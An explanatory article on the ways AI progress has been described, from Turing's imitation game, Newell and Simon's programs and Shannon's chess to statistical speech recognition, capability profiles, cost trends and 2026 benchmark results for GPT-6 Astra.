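# How AI Progress Has Been Described: From Machine Minds to Separate Capabilities

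## What do people mean by progress in AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem or translating a letter. Since the 1950s, people have described its progress in several ways. Some ask how close machines have come to a human mind. Others follow scores on shared tests, and still others list the individual abilities that machines have or still lack. The same machine can look quite different under each description.

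GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. It is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write, solve problems and operate software. At the launch briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (artificial general intelligence, a contested name for AI with human-like breadth of ability). He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave test scores, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That score was about ten points above the best rival in the company's table and nearly fifteen above OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

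*LLM4Robot-Bench* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Astra could control a robot in 16 household jobs, with three attempts at each. Astra succeeded in 80.0% of real-world attempts at jobs that only required gripping an object in the right place and lining it up, such as hanging a hat on a rack. The success rate was 47.6% for jobs that also required controlled force, such as pulling the cap off a marker. Astra failed all twelve attempts at the four jobs that required the robot to let go and grip again while still controlling its force, such as unscrewing a bottle cap.

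GPT-6-Astra was better at mathematics and some physical tasks, but still unable to do other physical tasks. A broader study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), tested the model on twelve robotics benchmarks after letting it study recorded demonstrations. The model matched or beat the best published result on most of them. On real robots, it was good at picking things up from a table but much less reliable with soft objects, precise contact and long jobs.

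### The machines and the tests

Researchers have built AI systems using two broad kinds of methods. Symbolic AI programs reason by manipulating symbols according to rules that people wrote. A symbolic mail filter might contain the rule that a message from an unknown sender offering a prize is junk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* points out that many of the formal tools for such programs, including first-order logic, come from philosophy. Statistical methods estimate probabilities or other parameters from data instead of relying on hand-written rules. A statistical mail filter uses thousands of messages that people have already sorted to estimate how much each word raises or lowers the odds that a message is junk.

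Neural networks are one family of statistical methods. A network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it predicts what comes next, and training adjusts the weights when the prediction is poor. After this stage, called pretraining, engineers usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. One system can also combine statistical methods with explicit rules. Before its robot tests, Astra, a statistical system, wrote explicit rules in the form of ordinary Python programs for calculating arm positions.

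A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It is saturated when the best systems do so well that their scores no longer distinguish them, as OpenAI reported for FrontierMath Tier 4. A benchmark score always depends on the test conditions as well as the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how a system copes with unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% when it ran through an adapter for its provider's interface, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). On one of the twelve robotics benchmarks, allowing Astra ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled its success. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests at the AI company Anthropic, found that a model's robotics score depended as much on the robot's body and the method of control as on the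 model.

Capability means what a system can do, regardless of the process inside it. Human-level AI is AI that matches people across some stated range of tasks, and authors choose different ranges. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the term to mean roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They note that any such standard shifts as better tools and schooling let people do more, so they fix theirs at what individuals can do today. OpenAI's charter, quoted by Franzen (2026) in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, instead refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". A robot's failure to open a bottle counts against meeting the charter's standard to the extent that valuable work is manual, but it has little bearing on the standard based on cognitive tasks.

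### Mind or performance, one scale or many

Descriptions of AI progress differ in what they compare and how they compare it, though people often confuse the two. Some compare inner minds, meaning a system's understanding, awareness or manner of thinking, while others compare outward performance, meaning results that anyone can check. Either comparison can use a single scale, which places every system, and usually humans too, somewhere from less to more intelligent, or a capability profile, which lists a separate score for each ability without combining them into one number. All four combinations occur.

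In the news, progress in AI most often means outward performance on a single scale. The research group Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each model one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains how such an index can work. It assumes that one number describes each model's capability, and estimates that number from the model's scores on many benchmarks. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is not strictly true, since one model may lead in coding and another in work with images, but finds that the number predicts most benchmark scores well. Genewein and colleagues borrow a purely theoretical measure, which defines intelligence as average performance over all tasks a computer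 could in principle pose, with simpler tasks given more weight. Nobody can run such a test, but they use it to describe intelligence as a continuum on which human level is one region.

Lee also breaks the Epoch index down by field, which gives a profile based on the same kind of evidence. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. Other profiles borrow their headings from psychology. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each system from its answers to test questions. Language and semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) come out among the strongest. Action planning and object permanence (understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight) are among the weakest. Although the headings sound like parts of a mind, the evidence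 is still performance on tests. The profiles of different systems in this study had much the same shape and differed mainly in overall level, so a profile does not always give a more complicated picture than a single scale. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes profiles whose scales refer to human populations, so that each score can be compared with human performance.

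Descriptions of an inner mind can also take the form of a ladder. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (Rosenbloom, 2023) sets out three nested levels. Immediate intelligence is what a rational agent's mind yields when it chooses the best action here and now. Cumulative intelligence adds learning over a lifetime, and full-spectrum intelligence adds awareness, feelings, language, collaboration and more. The levels rank kinds of mind, although the "inner" label doesn't fit perfectly, because Rosenbloom defines a mind by its function and surrounds the ladder with a wider space of approximations.

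The remaining combination appears in *Just aware enough* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate awareness in artificial systems. The paper cites medicine, where researchers on disorders of consciousness have increasingly stopped ranking patients' states along one dimension. It recommends the same for machines, so that an evaluation could find that a system has sophisticated awareness of one kind and almost none of another.

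Arguments about AI progress become confused when they change what is being compared partway through. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) treats general intelligence as something that emerges when specialised capacities work together as a whole. It then cites a finding that benchmark scores have become less closely correlated across models, and infers that AI is not on a path towards general intelligence. But the finding is about performance. It supports a conclusion about inner organisation only if correlations among scores reveal how the capacities inside each system fit together, and that needs a separate argument. People who hear Brockman's remark could make a similar mistake, because OpenAI defines AGI by the work a system does, while the term easily suggests a machine that thinks as people do.

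An overall score can also hide changes in separate abilities. On the Intelligence Index, a single number from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61, according to the firm's *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), whereas Epoch's index showed a four-point gain. Yet Astra gained six points on an exam of hard academic questions, and its rate of false answers on a knowledge test fell from 92% to 51%, while it lost about 80 rating points on a test of tasks from 44 occupations. Berman and colleagues found the same effect in Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had about the same average on eleven navigation tasks with a four-legged robot, but the newer model scored 24 points higher at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, and its score at getting around invisible walls fell from 15% to 3%. A profile of separate abilities shows such changes but often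 gives no overall ranking, because it places one system above another only under dominance, meaning that the system is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one.

### Doing more, and doing it for less

Progress can mean a gain in effectiveness, where a system does tasks that no earlier system could do, or does them more reliably. It can also mean a gain in efficiency, where a system does the same tasks with less money, time, data or human effort. Astra made both gains on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of ordinary computer use, scoring 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for its predecessor. One gain can also come without the other. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released within the month, scored one point below Astra on the Intelligence Index but was a large advance in efficiency, costing $0.72 per task instead of $3.26, as Artificial Analysis reported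 in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026).

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, separated the two kinds of gain with prices and scores from April 2024 to November 2025. To measure efficiency they fitted an equation of the form

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · time + error,

where "price" is the cost of running a model through a benchmark, and the logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for a fixed score. For the models that offered the best value at each date, prices fell by a factor of about five to ten a year. Over the same period the cost of running the most advanced models rose between 3 and 18 times a year, because those models were larger and did more computation for each answer.

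They then reversed the equation to estimate how fast scores rose, first without regard to price and then with price held fixed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, scores rose about half as fast with price held fixed, so roughly half of the measured progress there accompanied higher spending. The share was smaller for the mathematics and programming benchmarks. A rising line on a chart of scores may therefore reflect both better technique and higher spending, and readers cannot tell how much of each from the chart alone.

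Price is only one measure of what an AI system requires. *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress* (Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computation, hardware, network facilities and development time. A particular user could in principle weigh all of these against performance and arrive at one number. Because users weigh them differently, the paper suggests looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other system beats on one count without doing worse on another. Anything that pushes the frontier outward is an advance for some users. The paper's example is MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, on which a cluster of systems published after 2014 made more errors than the human level that earlier systems had already reached. These later systems seem pointless on a chart of error alone, but when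 the paper plots error against power consumption, some designs for specialised chips are on the frontier.

Speed and effectiveness can be hard to separate in robots, because an answer that comes too late may be useless. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 decisions a second, and the language models they tested made between 0.2 and 0.4. The researchers paused the simulated world while each model worked, to find out what it could do at its best. Without that pause, a faster model would be better at keeping a real robot from falling over.

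### Why the choice matters

How people describe progress determines which results they count as advances. GPT-6 Astra showed no advance on the Intelligence Index, a modest one on Epoch's index and a very large one in mathematics. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that measures of progress also influence what researchers work on next and where money goes. When only performance counts, they say, laboratories put too much effort into record scores and too little into systems that need less data or that others can reproduce.

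Forecasts depend even more on how intelligence is described. If intelligence is a single scale, a forecast of human-level AI is the date when AI reaches the human level on that scale. If it is a profile of separate abilities, each ability has its own date, and the forecaster has to say how many must reach human level for the system to count as human-level. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first system to match the median person on most cognitive tasks will already be far ahead of people on many of them, since AI does not reach human level in every ability at once. Forecasters also need to state the cost they assume, because the estimated probability of automating a job may change completely between "at a reasonable cost" and "at whatever cost", as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues observe.

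Some forecasts are about efficiency alone. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years. Costs could fall this much even if no AI system learned to do anything new. A prediction that machines will one day think as humans do is harder to check, because no benchmark score could settle it until the forecaster says what evidence would be enough.

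## How did the founders of AI describe progress?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed judging machines by an "imitation game" instead of asking "Can machines think?", a question he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The woman tries to help and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In a later version, a man takes the woman's part. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

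Players type their answers, so looks and voice don't count, and the questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample answers, the player declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and adds 34957 and 70764. The addition takes about half a minute, and the answer, 105621, is 100 too low. Later in the paper, Turing explained that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since perfect accuracy would give it away. The game therefore rewards likeness to a person, and getting better at arithmetic might not help a machine win. Turing accepted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from a person, but replied only that this need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well.

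The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said the year before that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that people cannot observe one another's feelings directly either. Examiners question pupils to find out whether they understand something or have only memorized it, and Turing wanted to judge machines the same way. He wanted a machine's outward performance to settle whether people could reasonably speak of it as thinking.

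In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) proposed that ten researchers spend two months of 1956 working from the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe every feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. On this view, researchers would make progress by understanding an ability well enough to program it, whereas a machine could win Turing's game even if its builders couldn't explain how it worked. McCarthy and colleagues thought that the difficulty of writing good enough programs was a bigger obstacle than the speed or memory of computers. They listed seven problem areas, including language, networks of artificial neurons, abstraction and self-improvement, and hoped for a significant advance in at least one. Each area could advance separately, and the proposal has no method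 for combining these advances into a measure of overall progress.

### Programs as theories of the mind

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted their programs to explain human thought as well as solve problems. They worked at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that served the US Air Force. From 1955, Newell used computer simulation as his main tool for understanding the mind, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997). Newell, Simon and the programmer J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on logic. They followed it with the General Problem Solver (GPS), which kept its general method separate from the facts about particular problems.

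That method was means-ends analysis. The program looks for a difference between the present situation and the goal, and then for an action that reduces that kind of difference. *General Problem Solver*, a short guide to the program, gives an example from logic. GPS has the expression "(P or Q) and R" and must turn it into "(Q or P) and R". It goes through these steps:

1. It compares the two expressions and finds that their left-hand parts differ.
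2. It sets a subgoal, which is to reduce that difference.
3. It picks a rule that deals with differences of this kind. Here the rule allows "A or B" to become "B or A".
4. It checks whether the left-hand part has the form that the rule requires. If it did not, making it fit would become a further subgoal.
5. It applies the rule, compares the result with the target, finds that they are identical and stops.

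Because subgoals can have subgoals, the same few steps also solve longer problems, such as the puzzle of ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries.

To find out whether people solve problems this way, Newell and Simon asked them to talk while they worked. In this method, which Waterman and Newell call protocol analysis, researchers transcribe what a person says and infer from it how the person processes information. Newell and Simon then compared the transcript with the program's trace, the printed record of its goals and steps. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes their 1961 conclusion that GPS was "a rather good first approximation" to a theory of certain kinds of thinking. He adds that the two records matched only "to some extent".

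Even a close match would have been weaker evidence than it seems. Newell and Simon (1975), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, report that many of GPS's basic mechanisms came from studying such transcripts, so some agreement was likely from the start. Simon was still confident in 1991, when he wrote that how people solve problems is "no great mystery" because programs closely simulate it. Anderson (1993) agreed that means-ends analysis is central to human thought but complained that the research had neglected learning. Newell spent much of his later career working on the inflexibility that kept programs such as GPS from becoming a general theory of the mind.

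The 1975 lecture, published in 1976, also explains why a working program can be evidence about minds. A physical symbol system is a machine that holds symbols (physical patterns), combines them into expressions, and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. An expression can stand for an object or for a process that the machine can carry out. General-purpose computers come very close to this definition. The physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough system of this kind could be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system.

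A program that proves theorems or plays chess supports the claim that manipulating symbols is sufficient for intelligence, because it shows that doing so can produce at least that much intelligent behaviour. A program whose steps match a person's supports the claim that manipulating symbols is necessary, because it suggests that the person does it too. Newell and Simon could therefore treat every new program as an experiment, and they added that nobody had a rival theory as specific as theirs. But the evidence for sufficiency came one task at a time, while they used "general intelligence" to mean the whole scope of human action. To argue that symbol manipulation could cover that scope, they pointed out that programs were getting better at each kind of task and that the range of tasks was widening.

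### Simon's predictions

Simon had put dates on this extrapolation long before. On 14 November 1957 he gave an address in Pittsburgh, published as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). He said that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that the range of problems they could handle would grow until it matched the range to which people had applied their minds. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces his four predictions for the next ten years.

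The first prediction was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. The second prediction was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Two years before the deadline, Dreyfus looked into one supposed breakthrough, a program's proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A leading figure in the field had written that the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that it dated back to Pappus, around AD 300.

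Simon also predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value. He didn't say which critics or how many, so this prediction is hard to judge. His last prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them, probably came closest to being right. By 1975, Newell and Simon reported, symbol-manipulation models dominated research on problem solving, concept learning and long-term memory, though these areas are only part of psychology.

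In 1960 Simon went further and predicted that machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in organisations in "much less than 25 years". This was a forecast of human-level AI across organisational work by 1985 at the latest. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM that quotes the forecast, concludes that the methods of the time "conspicuously failed to deliver" on it.

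### Chess as a test of thought

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon argued that chess was a good place to start because its rules and goal are exact, it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard, and people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. He reasoned that a good chess machine would therefore force people either to admit that thinking could be mechanised or to narrow what they meant by "thinking". He also hoped that work on chess would lead to progress on other problems, such as translation and circuit design. Turing had already described a restricted form of his own test, based on chess, in *Intelligent Machinery*, reprinted in Copeland's *The Essential Turing* (2004).

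A computer could not simply work out every possible game. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰. At a million variations a second, choosing the first move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. Shannon proposed looking a few moves ahead and giving each resulting position an approximate score. Without its terms for the king and for weak pawns, his example of a scoring formula is

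score = 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′) + 0.1(M − M′),

where the letters count White's queens, rooks, bishops, knights, pawns and available moves, and the primed letters count Black's. The program assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. It then picks the move for which that worst outcome is best, a procedure known as minimax. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. In Scientific American that year, Shannon named the chief weakness of such a machine, which was that it would not learn from its mistakes.

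Shannon's "type A" programs examine every line of play to a fixed depth, while "type B" programs follow only the lines that look promising. Programmers at first preferred type B, partly because of research on how human players think. Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* explains that this changed in the 1970s, when faster computers and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program, which used rules of thumb, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Deep Blue won in 1997 largely by searching an enormous number of positions on special-purpose hardware.

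Jansen (2022), in *What Was Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the match among the victories of "strong" AI, the attempt to create a general intelligence, and reports that enthusiasts think such victories bring machines closer to passing Turing's test. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) uses checkers to consider the case that such victories are not progress toward a mind. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel of IBM began writing a checkers program that learned from its wins and losses, partly to understand learning itself. Chinook, which became champion in 1994, was not designed to play like a person. It searched at least 19 moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and could look up the outcome of any of the more than 443 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces.

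The article raises the objection that Chinook mastered checkers without teaching anyone how people play it. It finds the objection hard to defend because brute-force methods had also worked well in fields such as bioinformatics, while imitating human thought had achieved less. Still, although the technique spread to bioinformatics, Chinook itself could only play checkers.

Newell and Simon's own account of intelligence also makes Deep Blue's win a less impressive step toward a mind. They wrote that for a system with limited resources, intelligence means choosing wisely what to do next. Deep Blue could examine far more positions than a human player, so it had less need to choose well, and its win is weaker evidence of that kind of intelligence than a human's would be.

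### Do solved problems stop counting?

AI researchers often complain that once a machine can do something, people no longer regard it as a sign of intelligence, a pattern known as the "AI effect". Turing noticed an early form of it. He wrote that sceptics were seldom impressed when somebody explained how a machine could do what they had said it never would, because they thought any mechanical method must be "really rather base".

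Turing compared the search for the mind to peeling an onion. Each time people find a mechanical explanation for one operation of the mind, they treat that operation as a skin and look for the real mind underneath, but there may be nothing underneath. He admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument. It does show the problem with discounting every ability as soon as somebody explains it. By that rule, human intelligence would no longer count as intelligence once scientists understood the brain. The researchers' complaint is fair when it is about this habit.

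The complaint that critics changed their standard for intelligence is less fair in the case of chess. People had valued chess as a sign of broader intelligence, and learning how Deep Blue won gave them a reason to doubt that it was one. Shannon had allowed for this response nearly fifty years earlier. Newell and Simon had insisted that programs are not black boxes and that researchers learn by opening them up, so they could hardly object to critics who looked at the method. Even Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth proposers, said in the 1990s that AI had produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains". Someone who had said that only a general mind could win at chess was wrong and should admit it, but can still reasonably deny that Deep Blue had a general mind.

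### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to extrapolating from early programs to general intelligence. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited him, through his brother, to evaluate its AI work. Dreyfus concluded that Newell and Simon's programs could solve certain problems but gave no insight into intelligence itself. He found that early, dramatic success was followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition.

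Dreyfus's clearest example was translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next ten years five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation without getting good results. Dreyfus quoted Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a specialist in the field, who said the early optimism arose because researchers had quickly solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard. Dreyfus later used the name "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating such a success as the first step on a continuous path to full intelligence.

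Dreyfus also argued that the path would end because people rely on three abilities that digital programs lack: a background awareness of things they are not attending to, a sense of what is essential, and a tolerance of ambiguity. He thought much intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer. Seymour Papert of MIT replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Dreyfus treated his own failure to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Papert also thought that Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess was muddled. Progress in chess soon supported Papert. In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, but by 1975 Newell and Simon reported that programs had begun to compete with serious amateurs.

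Bar-Hillel's point is harder to dismiss. Newell and Simon agreed that researchers had started with easy, well-structured tasks, and quick success on those is a poor guide to how long hard ones will take. They answered that progress had been slow but continuous, that little effort had gone into the work, and that no limit had yet appeared. This answers the charge of stagnation well, but does not show how far away general intelligence was.

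In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill criticised the same extrapolation in a report for Britain's Science Research Council. According to a column in Communications of the ACM, he supported practical work on industrial automation and computer research that helped to explain the brain, but opposed funding a new science of machine intelligence meant to bridge the two. The council had commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's AI laboratory in Edinburgh, so Lighthill was hardly a neutral judge. Historians disagree about how much the report affected funding elsewhere. The column also cites the historian Jon Agar, who argues that by blurring these categories to turn narrow achievements into vast promises, AI researchers had made themselves vulnerable to any critic who questioned the connection.

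With GPS, Newell and Simon tried to combine two aims, solving problems and explaining how people solve them. Lighthill's division separates these aims, since a program can be useful or model human thought accurately without doing both. Deep Blue's builders, for example, could later beat Kasparov without knowing how he thought.

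## How did statistical methods change what counted as progress?

Newell and Simon compared the steps their programs took with the steps people took. In the 1970s, a group at IBM began to judge its programs by how many words they got right, regardless of how they did it. IBM had set up the group in 1972 to make computers transcribe continuous speech. Its director, Frederick Jelinek, was an information theorist, who studied the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that IBM feared computers would soon be fast enough for everything its customers wanted, and that speech recognition appealed to the company because it would need so much computing.

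### Finding the likeliest words

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that arrives through a noisy channel. The speaker starts with a string of words, W. The speaker's voice, the room and the microphone turn the words into a signal, A. The computer has only A, and it looks for the words that most probably produced it:

Ŵ = arg max P(W given A) = arg max P(A given W) × P(W)

"Arg max" means the W that makes the quantity largest, and Ŵ is the computer's answer. By Bayes' rule, P(W given A) equals P(A given W) × P(W) divided by P(A). P(A) is the same for every W, so leaving it out doesn't change which W gives the largest value.

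The acoustic model gives P(A given W), the probability that someone who says these words will produce this signal. The language model gives P(W), the probability that someone would say these words at all. Many Americans pronounce "write a" and "ride a" almost alike. Suppose a speaker says "write a letter", the computer has narrowed the choice to that and "ride a letter", and P(A given W) is slightly higher for "ride a letter".

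| Candidate | P(A given W) | P(W) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| write a letter | 0.04 | 0.0001 | 0.000004 |
| ride a letter | 0.06 | 0.000001 | 0.00000006 |

From the sound alone, the computer would choose "ride a letter". But the language model gives "write a letter" a probability a hundred times higher before the sound is considered. When the two probabilities for each phrase are multiplied, the result for "write a letter" is about 67 times larger, so the computer gets the words right without needing any information about what a letter is.

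The hard part was estimating P(W) for natural English. One of the group's linguists, Stan Petrick, promised to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The group counted trigrams instead, which are runs of three words, and estimated the probability of each word from the two before it. If "write a" occurs 200 times in a collection of text and "letter" comes next 50 times, the estimate is 50/200, or 0.25. A trigram that never occurs in the collection would get a probability of zero, and the computer could then never choose it, even when somebody really said it. The group solved this by mixing in simpler counts:

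P(w₃ given w₁, w₂) = λ₃ · f(w₃ given w₁, w₂) + λ₂ · f(w₃ given w₂) + λ₁ · f(w₃)

Each f is a relative frequency in the text, and the weights λ add up to 1. "Ride a letter" then gets a small probability, because "letter" sometimes follows "a" and is a fairly common word.

Counting needs a lot of text, and little was available in electronic form. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* reports that IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed while fighting antitrust cases. By 1984 the group's system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words if speakers paused between words and had first trained it on their own voice. Jelinek remembers that it met its target of working almost in real time, but according to Communications of the ACM, a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence.

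Most language researchers of the time believed that a program needed grammar and knowledge. A rule-based parser works out a sentence's structure by matching it against hand-written grammar rules, which often allow more than one reading. "Flies" is a verb in "Time flies like an arrow" but part of a noun phrase in "Fruit flies like a banana", and to tell these apart the parser needs the information that fruit flies exist and time flies don't. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook, quoted in Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, listed "intelligence requires knowledge" among the field's few firm results. Researchers who agreed with her considered writing more knowledge into a program to be progress in itself. Douglas Lenat, who led the most ambitious project of this kind, Cyc, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years. A statistical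 program can instead learn from text that "fruit flies" is a common pair of words and "time flies" usually isn't a noun phrase, which requires data and computing time but few experts.

The two approaches overlapped more than this contrast suggests. IBM's first test sentences came from an artificial grammar with probabilities attached. Jelinek joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, but his group was sure that grammar would eventually help. The group tried adding parts of speech to the language model, without success. In 1987 it commissioned a collection of parsed sentences from Lancaster University so that a program could learn grammar from examples. IBM still welcomed linguistic ideas, but they now had to make the results more accurate.

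### From ALPAC to the common task method

Researchers in other laboratories adopted shared scores partly because John R. Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had twice attacked their field. Pierce chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reviewed machine translation for the US government. ALPAC (1966) found that no machine had yet translated general scientific text without a human editor. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed editors to make its output useful, and machine translation with editing took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

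The committee had measurements of how well people could use unedited machine translations. In a test with physics texts, people who read them were 21% slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. But tests with human readers are slow, and the committee complained that the government had "no reliable way to measure the quality of translation". This made it hard to tell whether systems were improving from year to year.

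Liberman (2010), in *Fred Jelinek*, writes that the report persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation research. The translation company Pangeanic considers this effect exaggerated, since some American projects continued, including one at Wayne State University. The report also recommended funding for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers (Hirst 2013), so the committee was not against the whole field.

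In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into petrol. More usefully, he complained that researchers built elaborate systems that failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything definite. He called such work "an experience, not an experiment". He also thought a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of English.

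Setting a target didn't by itself answer Pierce's complaint, because a target can be easy. In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, began a six-year speech project whose teams mostly used templates and hand-written rules. At the end it was declared a success because it had "met its goals". Jelinek's group could check how hard those goals were by calculating perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the computer has to choose from at each point. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power H, where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so a choice among eight equally likely words has an entropy of 3 bits and a perplexity of 8. Jelinek puts the perplexity of ARPA's test language at about 2 and of IBM's artificial language at about 7. IBM didn't compete in the project, and Jelinek was judging other groups' work by his own group's measure, but the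 comparison is still a good reason to distrust a score when nobody has measured how hard the task is.

The agency, by then called DARPA, started a new speech programme in 1986 under Charles Wayne. Jelinek's group had compared methods on fixed data with an automatic score, and Wayne extended this practice to competition between laboratories. In this common task method, the organiser gives every team the same training data and announces the scoring rule in advance. Each team then builds whatever system it likes. The organiser runs the systems on test material that the teams haven't seen, and a program works out the scores.

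In speech recognition the usual score is the word error rate. A program lines up the computer's transcript with a correct one and finds the smallest number of changes that separates them:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

The word error rate is (S + D + I)/N, where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose the speaker says "please write a letter to the bank today" and the computer types "please ride a letter to bank today now". The computer's version has one wrong word ("ride"), one missing word ("the") and one extra word ("now"). The correct transcript has eight words, so the rate is 3/8, or 37.5%. Leaving out "not" counts as one error, just like leaving out "the", even if it reverses the meaning of the sentence.

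This score only compares two strings of words, so it doesn't measure whether the computer understands anything. The tribute to Jelinek in the National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2011) likewise notes that, with his method, the machine can choose probable words without grasping what the sentence is meant to express. A team could lower its error rate with better grammar, better statistics or more data, and the gain would count the same. The resulting claim of progress, that new systems made fewer mistakes than old ones on a certain kind of speech, was modest and easy to check. Newell and Simon's claim for the General Problem Solver had required much more evidence, because they also had to show that people solved problems in the same way.

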